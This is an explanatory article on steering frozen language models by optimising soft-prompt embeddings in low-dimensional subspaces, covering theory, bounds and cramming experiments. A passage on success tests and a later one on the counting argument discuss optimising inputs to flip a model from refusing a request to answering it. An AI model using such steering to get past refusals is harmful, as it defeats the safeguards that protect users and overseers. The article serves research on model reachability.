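# Steering a language model to a chosen output by optimising prompt embeddings in a low-dimensional subspace

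## Soft prompts, subspaces and the tests of success

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People usually steer one by writing a prompt for it to continue. The model converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers before it computes anything else. Anyone with a copy of the model can instead use an optimisation routine to adjust those numbers directly until the model produces a text chosen in advance. The resulting input need not correspond to any words. Some experimenters also confine the routine to a few directions in the space of possible inputs, which lets them measure how many adjustable numbers it takes to obtain a given output.

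### From text to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses that number to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector of d numbers, the embedding of one token. After the lookup, the model works only with vectors, and it can process ones that are not in the table, as *Prompt Embedding Inputs* notes in the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models.

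A prompt made of real tokens is a hard prompt. A soft prompt consists of one or more input vectors that an optimiser sets directly, without looking them up in the embedding table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 isolated points in a continuous space of d dimensions, but each vector in a soft prompt can be any point in that space. The possible values of a soft prompt with m vectors form the full input space, which has dimension D = m × d. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers each give D = 20,480.

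The method also uses a frozen model, one whose weights (the billions of numbers set by training) stay fixed. In ordinary training, backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Backpropagation can also do this for the input vectors. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) describes a loop in which the experimenter attaches new vectors to the front of the embedded input, runs the model, compares its prediction with the target, propagates the error backwards, and updates only the new vectors. Hard prompts cannot be updated this way because there is no small step from one token to another.

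### The loss

The optimiser needs a single number to reduce. Call the target completion y₁ … yₙ, where each yᵢ is a token, and call the soft prompt P. The loss is

L(P) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | P, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

with the sum running over all n target tokens. A token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half adds one bit and a probability of one quarter adds two, so the total is the number of bits by which the target still surprises the model. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the same sum as the objective for fine-tuning, where the weights move and the input stays put, and note that maximising the log-probability is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss.

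Each term is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have generated in their place. This method, called teacher forcing, reduces computation because one pass through the model scores every position at once. It also keeps an error at one position from spreading to the next.

To train a soft prompt for a task instead of one fixed text, the experimenter puts the user's input between the soft prompt and the answer, and sums the loss over many labelled examples, using the same soft prompt for all of them.

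### Who can supply vectors

Nobody can type a soft prompt, so a person who reaches a model through a chat window or a text-only interface can use only hard prompts. They send characters, the provider's tokeniser turns these into token numbers, and the embedding table supplies the vectors.

Anyone who has a model's weights, for example by downloading an open-weight model, can input any vectors they like and compute gradients. Some servers also let users without the full weights supply vectors. vLLM accepts prompt vectors over a network if the operator turns the feature on, but its documentation warns operators to do so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in a commercial serving product, mainly as a way to keep the text of a sensitive prompt off the server. It lists access to the model's embedding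 layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite.

A service can accept vectors without providing gradients. A client without the weights would have to optimise on a copy of the model or search by trial and error using the model's outputs, as black-box tuning does. The experiments therefore rely on open-weight models, most of them fairly small. A successful soft prompt mainly shows how a network responds to inputs that ordinary users cannot send. It does not establish whether some sentence would have the same effect.

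### Where the two ideas came from

Prompt optimisation of this kind began as a way to save storage, because fine-tuning a large model for each of many tasks leaves one full copy per task. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) froze the language models GPT-2 and BART and trained only a short run of vectors, or "virtual tokens", placed before the input at every layer of the network. These vectors contain about 0.1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning adjusts. The method matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences but fell somewhat short at summarising news articles. Li and Liang also noted that continuous vectors are strictly more expressive than real words, since a soft prompt can use the embedding of any word as well as other values.

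A few months later Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, restricted the idea to the input layer and called it prompt tuning. They tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with T5 models of several sizes. Soft prompts performed worse than full tuning in the smaller models but matched it at 11 billion parameters, with over 20,000 times fewer trained numbers. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results.

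The subspace idea is older and started with weights. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wanted to know how many parameters a training problem really needs. Their illustration is a list of 1,000 numbers in which the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. There are only ten conditions to meet, so from any solution one can move in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is 10: the smallest number of coordinates with which it can still be solved to a stated standard. (Some papers use the same term for the estimated dimension of a cloud of points, which is a different quantity.)

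For real networks they could not calculate the answer, so they measured it by training inside randomly oriented subspaces of growing size and noting the size at which good solutions first appeared. A digit classifier with 199,210 weights reached 90% of its usual performance with about 750 coordinates. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did the same for pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 coordinates to reach 90% of full performance at recognising paraphrases in a small dataset, and 774 on a much larger set of question pairs. These counts are for directions in the space of weights, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for prompts.

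Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, had already combined a random projection with a frozen language model, an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network). For each sentence, they optimised a vector to make the network reproduce that sentence. They multiplied the vector by a fixed random matrix and added the result to the network's internal state at every step. Recovery improved as the vector's dimension increased, and levelled off once it matched the dimension of the state.

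### Searching in a subspace

To restrict a search over soft prompts, write the D numbers of the prompt as one long column and set

P = P₀ + Az

P₀ is a starting prompt. The k numbers in z are the coordinates, and A is the projection matrix, with D rows and k columns, that turns coordinates into a soft prompt. With A fixed, changing z moves P within a flat k-dimensional slice of the full input space that passes through P₀. This slice is the search subspace. Backpropagation still gives the gradient with respect to P, and multiplying it by the transpose of A gives the gradient with respect to z. Li and colleagues start z at zero so that the search begins at P₀. They also scale each column of A to length one so that a step in z produces a step of about the same length in the full space.

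Prompts are convenient here because D is small. Aghajanyan and colleagues calculated that an ordinary matrix mapping 1,000 coordinates to the weights of RoBERTa-Large would take 1.42 terabytes to store, and used a structured matrix instead. For the five-vector prompt above, an ordinary matrix with 1,000 columns has about 20 million entries.

A two-dimensional example shows what the restriction does. Suppose a soft prompt is a point (p₁, p₂), P₀ is the origin, and the search has one coordinate, z. A is then a single direction, so the search can reach only points on one line through the origin. Suppose also that the model produces the target whenever the prompt is on the "success line" p₁ + p₂ = 1. This is a two-dimensional version of an example in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026). With A = (0.6, 0.8), the search line crosses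 the success line at z ≈ 0.71, which is the prompt (0.43, 0.57). One coordinate is also enough with almost any other direction, because the search line misses the success line only if the two are parallel.

If the target appears only at a single point away from the origin, a random line misses it with probability one, so the search needs both coordinates. Araya and colleagues prove more generally that, for a random subspace and a flat success set to meet, their dimensions must add up to at least the dimension of the whole space.

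The success sets of real models are unlikely to be flat. When the right token scores clearly above the alternatives, a small change to the prompt leaves it on top, so the prompts that reproduce the output exactly form patches with some width. Suppose a patch is a disc of radius 1 centred 2 units from the origin. A random line through the origin hits it one time in three, so a single coordinate works for some draws of A and fails for others. Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the success set with certainty. By that definition any bounded patch needs the full space, so they also propose versions that tolerate a stated failure rate or thicken the success set slightly.

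How much k limits the search depends on how A is chosen. If the experimenter draws A at random and keeps it fixed, the search is confined to a k-dimensional subspace chosen without regard to where the solutions are. Success with a small k is then evidence that solutions are plentiful or well spread out.

A may also be learned and then fixed. On the sheet of paper, this means finding good prompts for several other targets, drawing the line that passes closest to them, and keeping it for the new target. The search is still confined to the line, but a low k is harder to interpret because the line's direction may already contain much of the information that the coordinates would otherwise have to provide.

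If the optimiser trains A together with z, k no longer limits which prompts the search can reach. The line can now turn during the search, so it can reach any point on the sheet. In any number of dimensions, even with k = 1, the optimiser can reach any prompt P* by setting the first column of A to P* − P₀, the first coordinate of z to 1 and any other coordinates to 0.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, use this joint form for cramming, which is optimising an input vector until a frozen model reproduces a given text from it. They train a new matrix, offset and set of coordinates for each text. With 256 coordinates and a vector of 4,096 numbers, the matrix alone has over a million trained entries, far more than the vector it produces. The benefit is easier optimisation, which is mainly how Tarasov and colleagues describe the effect. Li and Liang (2021) had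 a similar motive. Updating their prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, trained both, and then discarded the network. When Tarasov and colleagues froze a matrix learned on 50 texts and optimised only the coordinates z for new ones, the reconstructed length fell to a mean of 8.7 tokens.

Joint training can still put some prompts out of reach. *LoPT* (Guo, Damani and Chang, 2024) writes a soft prompt of several vectors as a product UV and trains both factors, so every vector in the prompt is a linear combination of the same few rows of V. With ten vectors of 1,280 numbers and two shared rows, this trains 2,580 numbers instead of 12,800. The two rows can point anywhere, though, so the search covers far more than two dimensions.

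### Tests of success

A count of coordinates means little without the standard behind it, and the experiments use four rather different standards.

Teacher-forced accuracy is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first when it receives the correct tokens before them. Greedy reproduction is more demanding. It tests whether the model produces the target from the soft prompt by greedy decoding, in which the model repeatedly takes its most probable next token and adds it to its own input.

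Teacher-forced accuracy can be nearly perfect when the text the model generates on its own is almost entirely wrong. Suppose the target is a 100-token weather report that opens with "Rain fell on the harbour". After optimisation, the model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.41 as the opening word and "Rain" 0.38. At each of the other 99 positions, given the correct preceding text, the right token has a probability of 0.99. Teacher-forced accuracy is therefore 99%. The total loss is also low, just under 2 in natural logarithms, with the first token contributing about 0.97 and each of the others about 0.01. But under greedy decoding the model begins with "Snow", and every later prediction then depends on a context that was not used in the optimisation. The result may be a ski report that matches the target at hardly any position.

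The same error at the hundredth token would have made only that token wrong. Accuracy averaged over positions doesn't reflect this difference. Only a perfect score under teacher forcing guarantees the same score under greedy decoding, because if the model ranks every target token first given the correct predecessors, greedy decoding gets the first token right, so it has the right context for the second, and so on. The weather report example is only mildly exaggerated. For the small open model Llama-3.2-1B, Tarasov and colleagues found 99.0% accuracy under teacher forcing and 0.2% under greedy decoding, with the errors concentrated in the first two tokens. Subramani and colleagues had seen the same effect in their LSTMs, which rarely produced a correct word after a wrong one.

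Task accuracy instead measures whether the soft prompt makes the model give right answers on examples it was not tuned on, and the answer may be a single label. Lester and colleagues judged their prompts this way. Work on intrinsic dimension usually adds a threshold, most often the rule from Li and colleagues that a subspace passes if it reaches 90% of the accuracy of full training. If full training reaches 85%, the subspace needs 76.5%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50%, a score of 76.5% captures only about three quarters of what full training gained over chance.

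The remaining standard is a change of behaviour, for instance from refusing a request to answering it, as judged by a person, a keyword rule or a second model. Many different replies can pass, so the success region in the input space should be much larger than for one exact text, and fewer coordinates may be enough to reach it. The result also depends on the judge. If the optimisation targets only an agreeable opening phrase, the model can produce that phrase and then nothing useful, which a keyword rule may accept but a careful reader would reject.

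## Theory of how many outputs a subspace can reach

A search over k coordinates has a limited number of inputs to choose from, which caps how many different texts it can produce. This cap depends only on k. The search can also follow only part of the loss gradient, so each step reduces the loss less than it would in the full input space, by an amount that depends on k/D, where D is the dimension of the full space.

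### Counting the inputs

Under greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same text, so N inputs can produce at most N different texts of a given length. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 2^16 = 65,536 values, so with a fixed projection matrix, k such coordinates give at most 2^(16k) inputs.

A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^n texts of n tokens. The Llama 3 models have 128,256 tokens, so picking out one takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. At 16 bits per coordinate, k coordinates can index every text of n tokens only if 16.97n ≤ 16k. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, make this calculation for a whole input vector of 2,048 numbers, whose 32,768 bits could index every text of up to about 1,931 tokens. The limit falls to about 241 tokens for 256 coordinates and about 30 tokens for 32.

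The cut-off in text length is sharp. With 32 coordinates, the search can reach at most about one in 17,000 of all 31-token texts and one in two billion of all 32-token texts. A real model will reach fewer because many neighbouring inputs produce the same text.

The limit on the number of reachable texts does not depend on the subspace's direction. A learned projection matrix may put more useful texts within reach than a random one, but any fixed matrix allows at most 2^(16k) texts. If the optimiser trains the matrix afresh for each text, as Tarasov and colleagues did, the limit is that of the whole vector, which is about 3,862 tokens for 4,096 numbers.

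The maximum number of outputs that hard prompts can reach is much lower. There are |V| times as many eleven-token texts as ten-token prompts, so ten-token prompts cannot reach them all.

All of this depends on finite precision. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the parts of modern networks as functions on continuous spaces, and defines such a function as surjective if every output has at least one input that produces it. Counting cannot rule out surjectivity in that setting, because a single real number can take infinitely many values, whereas a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536.

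### Why a predictable text can be longer

The number of reachable outputs does not constrain the length of any particular output. Suppose one value of a single coordinate makes the model count upwards from 1, and another makes it repeat the alphabet. Both outputs can run to thousands of tokens, but choosing between them takes only one bit because the rest of the information needed to produce them is in the model's weights.

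The target's loss in bits without a soft prompt is a better measure of how much information the soft prompt must supply. The probabilities of all n-token texts add up to 1, so at most 2^H of them can have a probability of 2^(−H) or more. Hence 16k bits are enough to label every n-token text whose total loss is 16k bits or less. If the model's loss on a certain kind of prose is 4 bits a token, 32 coordinates provide enough labels for all such passages of up to 128 tokens, compared with 30 tokens for arbitrary strings. This shows only that there are enough labels, and the model may not use them this efficiently.

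Kuratov and colleagues define information gain as the number of bits by which an optimised vector lowers the cross-entropy of its target text. In their experiments, a vector's capacity depended on the model's uncertainty about the text, not on the text's length.

### A bound for transformers

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turn the count into a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They assume that every number in the input lies between −r and r, and that the model cannot distinguish two inputs within the same small cube of side ε. One number then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and a vector of d numbers has at most

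C(ε) = (1 + 2r/ε)^d

The proof is a packing argument. Balls of radius ε/2 centred on the distinguishable inputs do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius r + ε/2. Dividing the volume of the large ball by that of one small ball shows that there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^d distinguishable inputs.

A soft prompt of m vectors has at most C(ε)^m distinguishable values, against |V|^n texts of length n. When

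n > m · ln C(ε) / ln |V|

there are more texts than prompts, and some texts are unreachable. The reachable share is at most C(ε)^m / |V|^n, so each further token divides this ceiling by |V|. That is an exponential fall, and with a vocabulary of 128,256 it is a very steep one.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the published constants give a bound close to the simple count. Its vectors have 2,048 numbers, r is about 41, and ε is 2^(−10), the gap between 1 and the next number in the 16-bit format. Each number therefore has about 84,000 distinguishable values, or 16.4 bits, and the bound is about 1,974 tokens per vector. Meyer and colleagues estimated r from the models' final-layer vectors for random strings of tokens, and optimised soft prompts could well be larger. However, the bound depends on r only through a logarithm, so doubling r would add one bit per number and raise the bound by about 6%.

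The restriction to greedy decoding also loses little generality. Meyer and colleagues point out that if no prompt produces a text greedily, then no prompt gives it more than a 50% chance under random sampling. Whatever the prompt, at least one of the text's tokens is not the model's first choice, so that token has a probability of at most one half.

The test of the theorem used soft prompts of one to five vectors, optimised for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The targets were random strings of tokens and passages from old books, with 20 targets for each combination of text length and number of vectors. An attempt counted as a success only if greedy decoding reproduced the whole text. The result for each number of vectors was the text length at which half of the attempts succeeded.

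Success stayed high up to a certain length, then fell steeply. The length at which success fell to half grew almost linearly with the number of input vectors. For Pythia-1B, the conference slides by Meyer and colleagues give a slope of about 137 tokens per input vector, with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Natural text could be reproduced at greater lengths than random strings.

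For natural text in seven models, the bound was between 7.8 and 20.4 times the measured slope. Meyer and colleagues narrowed the gap by dropping two simplifications. They fitted a tighter shape around sampled internal vectors, because real vectors fill only part of the ball. They also allowed for tokens having very unequal shares of the space. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token is the top prediction in about 81% of the sampled volume, and most tokens have almost none. With both corrections, the ratios fell to between 4.6 and 10.8, so two of the seven models still slightly exceed the "factor less than 10" stated in the paper's abstract.

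The straight lines and sharp drops fit the theorem, but they don't show that finite precision limits the models. The theorem gives only an upper bound. The measurements depend on an optimiser that ran for 3,000 steps on each target, and an optimiser that fails beyond a certain amount of text per vector would produce similar curves. A more direct test would be to change the numerical precision. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in model training, has three fewer bits of precision than the format used in the calculation, so switching to it should lower the bound by nearly a fifth. If the measured slope did not change, something other than precision would be limiting it.

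Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of reachable texts stays finite however long the prompt is. This requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. They compare the result with an experiment in which they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied somewhat longer strings well, but failed abruptly as the length increased further. The comparison is weak because the theorem's threshold for Llama-3.2-1B is a length with more than 10,000 digits, so the theorem cannot explain failures on strings that fit in the model's context window.

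### The same bound in a subspace

The theorem concerns the full input space, but the packing argument also applies to a search subspace. The subspace version below is derived from that argument and is not a published result.

A flat k-dimensional slice through the centre of a ball of radius r is a k-dimensional ball of the same radius, and a slice that misses the centre is smaller. The slice therefore contains at most (1 + 2r/ε)^k distinguishable prompts, and some texts become unreachable when

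n > k · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln |V|

D no longer appears in the formula. With the constants for Llama-3.2-1B, 256 coordinates give a ceiling of about 247 tokens, close to the 241 from the simple count. Meyer and colleagues measured a 14.3-fold shortfall for this model. If the same factor applied inside a subspace, 256 coordinates would in practice be enough for about 17 tokens of ordinary prose. This is a guess, because the factor may differ in a subspace.

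The derivation treats two prompts as identical when they are less than ε apart as whole vectors, but real hardware rounds each number separately. Along a slanted line, the numbers in the prompt cross their rounding boundaries at different points, so the line can pass through more distinct prompts than its length divided by ε. Counting the regions these boundaries create in the slice gives at most log₂(eD/k) extra bits per coordinate, where e ≈ 2.718. For k = 256 and D = 2,048 that is 4.4 bits, which raises the ceiling from 247 tokens to about 314. If the coordinates themselves are stored in 16 bits, these extra bits are unavailable and the limit of 2^(16k) still holds.

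Changing a model's behaviour takes far less information than producing an exact text. Whether a model refuses or answers a request is a single bit, so one coordinate could be enough to make the switch, according to the counting argument. However, that argument doesn't show whether a small subspace contains a prompt that causes the switch. The slope of the loss can be used to make a first estimate of whether it does.

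### How much of the gradient a subspace keeps

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the starting prompt P₀, and let the optimiser take a small step of length s. If we treat the loss as linear over this step, the best step in the full input space points directly against g and lowers the loss by s|g|. A step inside the subspace lowers the loss by at most s|g_V|, where g_V is the projection of g onto the subspace.

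The squared length of g is the sum of its squared components along any D perpendicular axes. If the axes are chosen at random, each accounts for 1/D of the total on average. A random k-dimensional subspace is the span of k such axes, so it keeps k/D of the squared length on average, and the step achieves about √(k/D) of the full effect. With k = 256 and D = 4,096, the subspace keeps about one sixteenth of the squared length, and the step has about one quarter of the full effect. In spaces this large, most random subspaces give a result within a few hundredths of one quarter.

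The table sets this estimate beside the simple count for one vector of 4,096 numbers, with 16-bit coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,256.

| Coordinates k | Ceiling for arbitrary text | Share of the full first-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 token | 1/64 |
| 16 | 15 tokens | 1/16 |
| 256 | 241 tokens | 1/4 |
| 1,024 | 965 tokens | 1/2 |
| 4,096 | 3,862 tokens | 1 |

A longer soft prompt changes only the last column. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, D is 20,480, and 256 coordinates keep about 11% of the first-order effect, compared with 25% for a single vector.

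Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, state a more general rule. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and the budget s is the largest alteration allowed. There is more than one way to measure an alteration. The ℓ² norm is its ordinary length, and the ℓ^∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. For an ℓ^p norm with p above 1, the rule says that success depends on s and k only through

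s · (k/D)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

If the size of a change is measured by its ordinary length, p and q are both 2, and the factor is √(k/D) as before. If it is measured by the largest change to any single number, q is 1 and the factor is k/D. Someone who can alter only one sixteenth of the input numbers therefore needs 4 times the budget under the first measure and 16 times under the second.

The rule follows from a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and decides by the sign. If an attacker may alter only k of the D input numbers, the smallest alteration that flips the sign has size |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ^q norm of the k corresponding weights, which is the q-th root of the sum of their |wᵢ|^q. A random choice of k numbers captures k/D of the full sum on average, so the norm of their weights is about (k/D)^(1/q) of the full norm. Godfrey and colleagues note that Fawzi and colleagues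 had already derived the version for ordinary length in 2016, showing that the smallest successful alteration grows as √(D/k). The general rule held closely in Godfrey and colleagues' tests on image classifiers with random subspaces.

A search over soft prompts usually has no budget limiting how far the optimiser can move, so the rule matters much less. In a linear model without a budget, k would hardly matter, because moving along almost any single direction is enough if the optimiser goes far enough, perhaps a hundred times as far as in the full space. The same was true of reaching the success line in the earlier two-dimensional example.

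Deep networks are not linear over such distances. The gradient at P₀ describes the loss nearby, but after a few steps the optimiser follows different gradients, which may align with the subspace more or less than the first one did. Moving further also stops helping at some point, because transformers rescale vectors inside each layer, so a very long input vector has much the same effect as a shorter one in the same direction. An exact text adds another difficulty because every token must rank first at once, and a move that raises one token may lower another.

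The estimate also assumes that the subspace is chosen without regard to the gradient. A one-dimensional subspace along the gradient g keeps all of it, and a projection matrix learned from other targets may keep more of it than a random one. Godfrey and colleagues warn that some subspaces probably work better than random ones. For soft prompts, √(k/D) is best read as the effect of a first small step in a random subspace, not as a prediction of where a long search will end.

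### Reachable outputs and the limits of search

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows a definition from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a fixed piece of text, an output is reachable if at least one prompt within a length limit, placed before the text, makes the model produce that output immediately after it under greedy decoding. The reachable set is the set of all such outputs. It depends on the fixed text, and it can grow but never shrinks as the length limit rises.

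They tested hard prompts of up to ten tokens on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with a single token as the target. The fixed texts came from Wikipedia. For over 97% of 5,000 such texts, the search found a prompt that made the model continue with the article's actual next token. Some of these targets must already have been the model's first choice. In a second test, the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, and at least 85% of them were reachable.

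The most demanding test drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, down to the least likely token. For Falcon-7B, the search succeeded for 46.43% of them. In these cases, the prompt length needed was only weakly related to the target's original rank. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a low initial probability is poor evidence that an output cannot be reached.

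The search found no prompt for more than half of the targets, and a shortage of prompts cannot explain this. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are 2^160 prompts of ten tokens and only 2^16 possible outputs, or 2^144 prompts for each output on average. The prompts may be spread so unevenly over the outputs that none produces these targets after that particular text. Or suitable prompts may exist and the search missed them, since it could examine only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the reachable set.

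Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on which outputs a prompt can reach in a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which each position gathers information from the others. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and one from the prompt. To produce a chosen output vector exactly, the prompt has to cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from that vector. If the prompt has m vectors, each no longer than M, the amount it can cancel has an upper limit proportional to m, and any output that requires more is unreachable. The limit also rises steeply with M, so it barely constrains soft prompts whose vectors can be any length. It does not apply to a model with many layers.

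Searches usually find far fewer reachable outputs than a counting bound allows. When a search succeeds, anyone can confirm that the target is reachable by running the prompt. When a search fails, the target may be unreachable, or the optimiser may have stopped too early or started in a bad place. A counting argument can prove that most texts of a given length are unreachable, but it does not identify any of them.

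With a fixed projection matrix, a larger k enlarges the set of reachable prompts and usually makes the search easier, so either effect may explain a higher success rate. When the matrix is trained jointly, only the easier search can explain it.

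## Experiments that force an exact text with one unrestricted vector

By the counting argument, 4,096 numbers of 16 bits can give every text of up to 3,862 tokens a distinct label. The argument doesn't show whether an optimiser can find a vector that makes a real model write a given text. Kuratov and colleagues tested this by optimising a separate, randomly initialised vector for each passage, with all of its numbers free to change. Each optimisation ran for at most 5,000 steps and took between about a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

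### How much text one vector can hold

The passages came from PG-19, a collection of old books, with 50 passages at each length tested. A model passed at a length if it got more than 99% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. Llama-3.1-8B passed at 1,568 tokens, well over a thousand English words. It did not pass at 2,048, the next length tested, so its limit under these settings is between the two. Llama-3.2-3B passed at up to 1,024 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B at up to 512.

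The models may well have seen these books in training, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024 and with words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. For all three Llama models, the maximum lengths were the same for fan fiction as for the books, so memory of particular books explains little of the result. Random words were harder, but Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 792 tokens of them. This figure may be slightly inflated, because a tokeniser splits rare words into fragments, and the later fragments are easier to guess than the first.

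Other experiments gave similar results. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B reproduced every test text exactly from one optimised vector, including sequences of about 200 tokens and a set of Spanish tweets chosen for their hurtful content. Kuratov and colleagues also tested Mamba, a network that carries a running state forward and has no attention layers. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version reproduced 512 tokens, the same number as Llama-3.2-1B.

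The length of text a model can reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. The much smaller Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, the most that would fit alongside the vectors in its 2,048-token context window. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors. This is a large extrapolation, since their multi-vector tests used only the two smaller models and at most 32 vectors.

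Encoding a 1,568-token passage in one vector reduces the input positions it takes up from 1,568 to one, but it doesn't save storage. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 8,192 bytes, which Kuratov and colleagues calculate is more than the passage takes up as plain text. An ordinary compression program shrinks the same books to less than half their size.

### Measuring capacity in bits

A token count includes words that the model could have predicted without the vector. Information gain corrects for this by measuring only how much the vector lowers the loss, in bits.

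An unaided model might give the four tokens of a stock phrase probabilities of 1/256, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for a total loss of 8 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 bits. If an optimised vector raises all four probabilities to 0.84, each token's loss is about 0.25 bits, so the total falls to about 1 bit and the information gain is about 11 bits. Four unrelated words, each a single token with an unaided probability of 1/4,096, have a total loss of 48 bits. A vector that raises their probabilities to 0.84 has an information gain of about 47 bits, more than four times that of the first vector, although both produce four tokens.

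The measurements by Kuratov and colleagues show the same contrast:

| Model | Books, tokens | Random words, tokens | Books, gain in bits | Random words, gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |

For the largest Llama model, the token counts differ by a factor of two, but the gains differ by about 7%. The optimiser could fit a passage perfectly if its unaided loss was below the model's typical gain. If the loss was higher, the vector reduced it by roughly that gain. Llama-3.2-1B has a typical gain of 2,120 bits, so it should be able to reproduce a passage with an unaided loss of 1,800 bits, while a passage with an unaided loss of 3,000 bits should be left with about 880.

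The gain depends on the vocabulary, so the Llama and Pythia rows can't be compared. Within the Pythia row, the gain is 40% higher on random words than on books, so it doesn't seem to reflect a fixed capacity. The gain also depends on the loss function, because it rises with the model's confidence in each correct token, while reproducing the text only requires that token to rank first. Tarasov and colleagues altered the loss to reduce the pressure to keep raising a token that was already ahead. In one such setting Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,557 tokens with a gain of 2,141 bits, and in another it reproduced 1,509 tokens with a gain of 4,834 bits. Comparisons between texts are therefore safest when the training procedure stays the same.

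### Whole texts in a single pass

In these experiments, the text already in place helps the model predict the rest, so the vector only has to start the text and supply whatever the model cannot predict from it. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by filling the whole input with optimised vectors and taking the model's top prediction at every position in a single pass. The model never received any target tokens, so an early error could not affect later predictions.

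Copying one vector into every position hardly worked. Llama-3.2-1B reached 45% accuracy on two-token targets. Two vectors were enough for the same model to reproduce 256 tokens almost perfectly, provided the first appeared once and copies of the second filled the remaining positions. The longest book passages to reach 99% accuracy were 362 tokens long for Llama-3.2-1B and 724 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The second vector need not contain anything specific to the text. Mezentsev and Oseledets used the same second vector for 256 passages and optimised only the first vector separately for each. With the best of ten random starts, they still got essentially perfect reproduction, though the average over starts fell to 83%. Sharing the first vector and optimising the second worked about as well, so neither position has a fixed role. They suggest that the model may need one distinguishable vector that its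 attention layers can attend to by default, but they did not test this.

For random words, single-pass generation conveyed about as much information as writing token by token. For natural text, it usually conveyed about half as much, and in the worst cases a fifth. One would expect this if the earlier words help mainly by making the next word easier to predict, which they barely do in a random string.

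Single-pass generation was also 279 times faster on average, although this figure leaves out the time spent finding the vectors.

Mezentsev and Oseledets then compared the solutions that different random starts produced for the same passage. Vectors midway along a straight line between two solutions failed to reproduce the text. However, they could optimise a curved path between the two so that the vectors along it still worked, and this path was never more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line. The solutions for a given text therefore appear to form a connected but curved region. Kuratov and colleagues had also found that straight lines between their single-vector solutions fail, but had not tried curves.

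### Progressive cramming

A 99% threshold allows 15 wrong tokens in a passage of 1,568, and when the model generates text on its own, one early error can ruin everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues designed progressive cramming to remove this tolerance. If the target begins "Rain fell on the harbour", the optimiser first finds a vector that makes "Rain" the model's top prediction. It then extends the target to "Rain fell" and continues optimising from that vector. Each time the model's top predictions match the whole target, the optimiser adds another token. It may spend up to 1,000 steps on each new token and 10,000 on the whole passage. It stops at the first extension it can't fit within these limits, and the result is the longest opening that the model reproduced in full.

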